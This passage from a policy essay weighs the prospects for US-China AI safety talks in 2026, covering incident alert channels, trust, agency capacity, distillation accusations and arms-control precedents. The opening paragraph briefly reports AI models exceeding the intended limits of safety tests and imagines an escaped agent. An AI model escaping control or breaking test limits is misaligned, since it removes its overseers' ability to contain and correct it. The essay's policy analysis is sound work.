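According to Kimmel, some American policymakers consider China itself the top AI safety risk. Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Khalid replies that neither the German case nor the Hugging Face break-in involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. He is right about those two cases, but the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists the Chinese model Kimi K3, along with Google's Gemini, among the models that went beyond the intended limits of a safety test this year. An accident could start in either country, so even someone who fears a Chinese lead above all would want to hear about an escaped Chinese agent.

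Many in Beijing doubt that the danger is as close as Americans say. Chinese companies have less computing power and think that AI able to improve itself beyond human control is still a long way off. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about social unrest and deepfakes of leaders. Chan still sees room to cooperate on two shared fears, cyberattacks and runaway systems, and a narrow agenda doesn't need more than that. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

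### Bad information or conflicting interests

Better information helps only when a government is about to make a mistake. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), an NPR interview, Seth Center, who helped lead the American side in Geneva, said that Beijing hears American executives warning that their own systems may be unsafe, and that it may see a chance to sell Chinese models around the world while the United States hesitates. A government that does this has knowingly accepted the risk to gain an advantage, so better information would not change its decision.

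Center is probably right that no exchange of reports would change such a choice. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects the proposed alert system to do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. But the second premise covers only mistakes like the false report about the Chinese cargo ship, which nobody wanted and better information stopped.

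### Whether Beijing would report honestly

Schaefer thinks a major security incident might persuade Beijing to control open-weight releases more tightly. But based on how China handled COVID-19, she expects Beijing to close itself off and not share what had happened. If so, the exchange would fail when it was most needed.

American conservatives make a broader complaint about Chinese promises. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), a Heritage Foundation paper, wanted to judge the September summit by whether China carried out its existing promises. Chinese purchases of American soybeans had picked up only weeks before, and an aircraft deal from May was reportedly falling apart. The paper therefore advised officials to be sceptical of AI guardrails they could not enforce or verify. The short-lived 2015 agreement on commercial hacking supports this advice better than the soybean purchases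 do. Washington can tell when China buys too few soybeans, but it may never learn about an accident that Beijing has hidden.

Even if Beijing is honest, it can report only what its companies find out, and some of them don't seem to look very hard. In The Korea Times, Thorbecke cites a Concordia AI finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year.

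Some former US officials think talks are worthwhile even if the Chinese side is evasive. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that Americans need to keep talking to see where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes her asking whether Washington wants to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

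This argument is a good answer to Americans who think that talks are a favour to Beijing. But Chinese officials can also read it and see that at least some Americans view a safety dialogue as a way to find weaknesses, which gives them a reason to send people who know little and will say little. Also, much of what Chu hopes to learn is about China's progress rather than its accidents, and knowing about a rival's progress can make a close race more dangerous.

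### Whether anyone could follow through

An honest report is of little use if nobody who receives it can both understand it and act on it. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap," in which the people who know how to test models are mostly not the people with power. It considers this gap a more immediate limit on the dialogue than mistrust, although it accepts that mistrust remains fundamental.

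On the American side, CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models, but it can't stop a release, and companies work with it voluntarily. It is also politically weak. In April the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA) has far more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice to open talks with China. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting since April 2024, so it has rare expertise, but only on that part of the subject. Bessent has the president's authority but a small staff.

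China has no equivalent of CAISI. Its closest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would complicate inviting it. The internet regulator controls which AI services may launch. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but can't give orders to the regulator, the planners or the army.

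The Asia Society says the Geneva talks did not survive the change of president because of this gap, since the generalists who ran them lacked technical capacity and authority over frontier models. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they didn't seem interested. This simpler explanation fits the timing better, because Washington returned to the subject within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do, without first reorganising its agencies.

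Some of the five matters require more government capacity than others. Passing on an urgent warning takes only a duty officer, a translator and a standing order. Judging the quality of the other side's safety tests takes specialists, and getting companies to change what they do takes officials with the power to make them. The incident channel could therefore start long before a serious exchange about testing, for which the Asia Society's estimate of at least one to two years looks reasonable. The talks may also force each government to decide who is in charge. The Asia Society hopes China will concentrate its testing in a smaller group of institutes with real powers.

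### What Washington might lose

Kimmel describes American critics who think Beijing gives up very little in direct talks and prefers to prolong them because this delays changes to the status quo. In their view, talks also let Beijing look like a responsible power. Kimmel points out that either government may want to talk without acting, since both like to have something to announce after a summit.

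Stalling by Beijing harms Washington only if Washington holds back measures it would otherwise have taken. It showed little sign of doing so in the autumn of 2026. While the two sides were arranging and holding their first talks, the United States accused six Chinese companies of distilling its models, ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and tightened its chip controls.

Washington may have dropped other measures that nobody outside government knows about. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding that the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept supplying critical minerals. But that understanding is part of the trade truce. The danger would be greater if Washington accepted Xiao's suggestion that governments avoid announcing sanctions just before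 a meeting, because frequent meetings might leave no time to announce them.

The other American worry is that secrets will leak. The distillation dispute shows how much Chinese companies may be able to learn without any talks. The NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale of the campaigns and to how the companies got access.

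According to the advisory, the six companies have sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 and collected billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. They hid behind resellers and proxies known as "transfer stations", and teams of developers shared paid subscriptions. Some requests were meant to draw out a model's step-by-step reasoning. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China calls the accusation groundless, and Schaefer reports a newer Chinese argument that banning distillation is itself an unfair trading practice.

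If the agencies are right, a few short incident reports a year would add very little to what Chinese companies already learn by using American products. Access to the models themselves would add more. Some Chinese researchers argue that they can't properly assess a system's safety without it, and the Asia Society notes that Washington can easily interpret this as a request for sensitive technology. American officials can refuse access and still exchange warnings, because none of Xiao's five matters depends on it.

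### Safety as a form of containment

Beijing's main objection is that AI safety could become another way to hold China back. Sullivan told the *Los Angeles Times* that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". People who attended the Geneva meeting recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls.

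Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned before the September talks that they could be another attempt to contain China's technological rise. After Amodei called for a slower pace of development, China Daily accused Anthropic of a "self-serving bid for profit". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that other state media called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

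Think-tank scholars share the suspicion but express it as conditions for cooperation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets three in an essay that AI Safety in China summarises. Cooperation must be reciprocal, with both sides exchanging incident reports and test methods. It must be limited to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and nuclear command, and it must be open to developing countries. Cai adds that AI security shouldn't become an excuse for treating open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers as threats. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes a similar demand for an equal role in setting international AI standards.

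Chinese officials have good reason for the suspicion. The United States justifies its chip controls on security grounds, and the controls slow Chinese AI companies down. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that on 17 November the foreign ministry accused Washington of having "repeatedly overstretched" the idea of national security. The controls have the same effect on a Chinese company even if American officials sincerely believe in the security reasons.

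But the objection applies mainly to agreements that would restrict what China can build, and a message that an agent has escaped doesn't restrict anyone. Trump's hostility to limits should also reassure Beijing on this point. He called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would help only China, so in September the Chinese and American governments were rejecting the same slowdown, each suspecting it would benefit the other.

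Cai's conditions are mostly easy to reconcile with Xiao's agenda. Reciprocity would require some patience, because American companies will probably have more incidents to report. Openness could cause delays if every developing country had to agree on a form before the US and China could use it. Cai's remark about cloud services is the hardest to accommodate, because it concerns American policy outside the talks. Six months after Cai's essay, Washington restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. If Beijing had made that remark a strict condition, it would have had to leave the talks.

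### Whether other disputes stop the talks

Thorbecke argues that the two governments must keep safety talks separate from their economic competition. They have instead put AI on the agenda of their trade negotiators, so events between September and November tested whether the dialogue could survive without that separation.

The US agencies published their distillation advisory on 8 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that He Lifeng and Bessent met in New York twelve days later. Within the week, the two presidents had agreed to set up the incident channel. In October, China's commerce ministry protested against the American order on civilian agencies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). He Lifeng and Bessent still held a video call in early November.

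The largest shock was the American rule of 16 November on chips and rented computing power. It also required licences to ship chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented overseas data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked to settle the dispute through consultation. Xi received Trump in Shenzhen three days after the rule appeared.

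These events show that Beijing doesn't automatically break off talks over technology disputes, even serious ones. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything else, except perhaps Taiwan.

A dispute over Taiwan may well be different from those in the autumn of 2026. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit there, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including drugs and climate change, even though climate change was the standard example of a danger that both countries shared. Climate talks resumed after about three months, much sooner than the maritime consultations. Kimmel recalls similar retreats after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the EP-3 collision in 2001. All three cases involved sovereignty or military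 force, and none of the 2026 disputes did.

Beijing also had reasons to keep talking that had nothing to do with AI. The trade truce expires in January, and Xi was about to host a summit. A Chinese walkout in September or November would have put both at risk. It is also unclear whether the AI round that the two sides planned for 27 November took place, so the record after the chip rule shows only that the presidents met as planned.

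Another possible explanation is that Beijing saw no point in cancelling the AI dialogue, which had produced very little by November 2026. Suspending talks is a way to punish the other side, so it makes most sense when the other side values them. Washington badly wanted military contacts in 2022, for example. If the incident channel becomes useful, suspending it could become more tempting.

### Small steps and larger agreements

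People who want to limit AI development itself object that hotlines and reports do not slow the race. Kimmel discusses a proposal called Plan A, modeled on arms control, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause the training of AI models by 2029. An incident channel might delay such an agreement if leaders used it to claim that they had dealt with the problem, or if it took up the time of the few officials who understand the subject.

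The test ban of 1963 gives this worry some support. In the late 1950s, public anger about radioactive fallout pushed the nuclear powers towards ending all tests. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The fallout largely stopped, and so did much of the public pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union both carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments didn't agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it still hasn't entered into force. But the choice in 1963 may have been between a partial ban and none, because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need.

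Supporters of small steps expect them to lead to larger ones. The German Marshall Fund suggests that modest talks now could be a foundation for more serious coordination later, and Sullivan described the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as "a breaking of the seal". Arms control history gives this view only mixed support.

| Confidence-building measure | Limits that followed | Did it help bring them about? |
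|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, June 1963 | Partial test ban, August 1963 | Probably little, as test-ban talks had begun in 1958 |
| European rules on announcing military exercises, 1975 and 1986 | Treaties on missiles (1987) and on conventional forces (1990) | Probably somewhat |
| US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | None on surface fleets | No sign of it |
| India-Pakistan agreements on nuclear sites, exercises and missile tests, from 1988 | None on nuclear weapons | No sign of it |
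| US-China maritime consultations, 1998 | None | No sign of it |

The best evidence that small steps lead to larger ones comes from Cold War Europe. In 1975, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted a few short-notice inspections a year that the host couldn't refuse. Moscow had resisted inspections on its own soil for decades. In 1987 it accepted far more intrusive ones in the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The Stockholm agreement gave both sides some practice with inspections. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race, may have been the main cause of both agreements.

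In the other cases the measures lasted for decades without leading to limits, which suggests that confidence-building measures don't lead to arms control by themselves. This doesn't prove that the measures replaced limits, because India and Pakistan, for example, might have rejected any cap on their arsenals even if they had never exchanged lists of nuclear sites.

The European process also took eleven years to get from announcing military exercises to inspecting them, whereas Plan A would pause training in about three years. If Plan A's supporters are right about how soon the danger will come, building confidence slowly could take too long even if it worked.

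However, small steps such as an incident channel do little to delay a larger agreement while neither government is offering one. Trump wants to leave AI as it is, and in September he wrote that China did too. Kimmel thinks China would rather catch up first, as with nuclear weapons. Center thinks a "mega treaty" to slow AI down is unlikely and asks whether the two sides could address a few narrow security risks separately. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) similarly accepts that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but identifies plenty for them to discuss.

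Whether small steps prepare for a larger agreement probably depends on which steps the governments choose. They wouldn't learn from running a hotline how to check how much computing power a company has used to train a model, and a limit on training would be worthless without such checks. None of Xiao's five matters covers these checks, but research on verification would, and Bucknall and colleagues rated its risks as minimal to moderate. American and Chinese researchers could start it now, without either government promising to limit anything, so that the tools would exist if both governments changed their minds after an accident.
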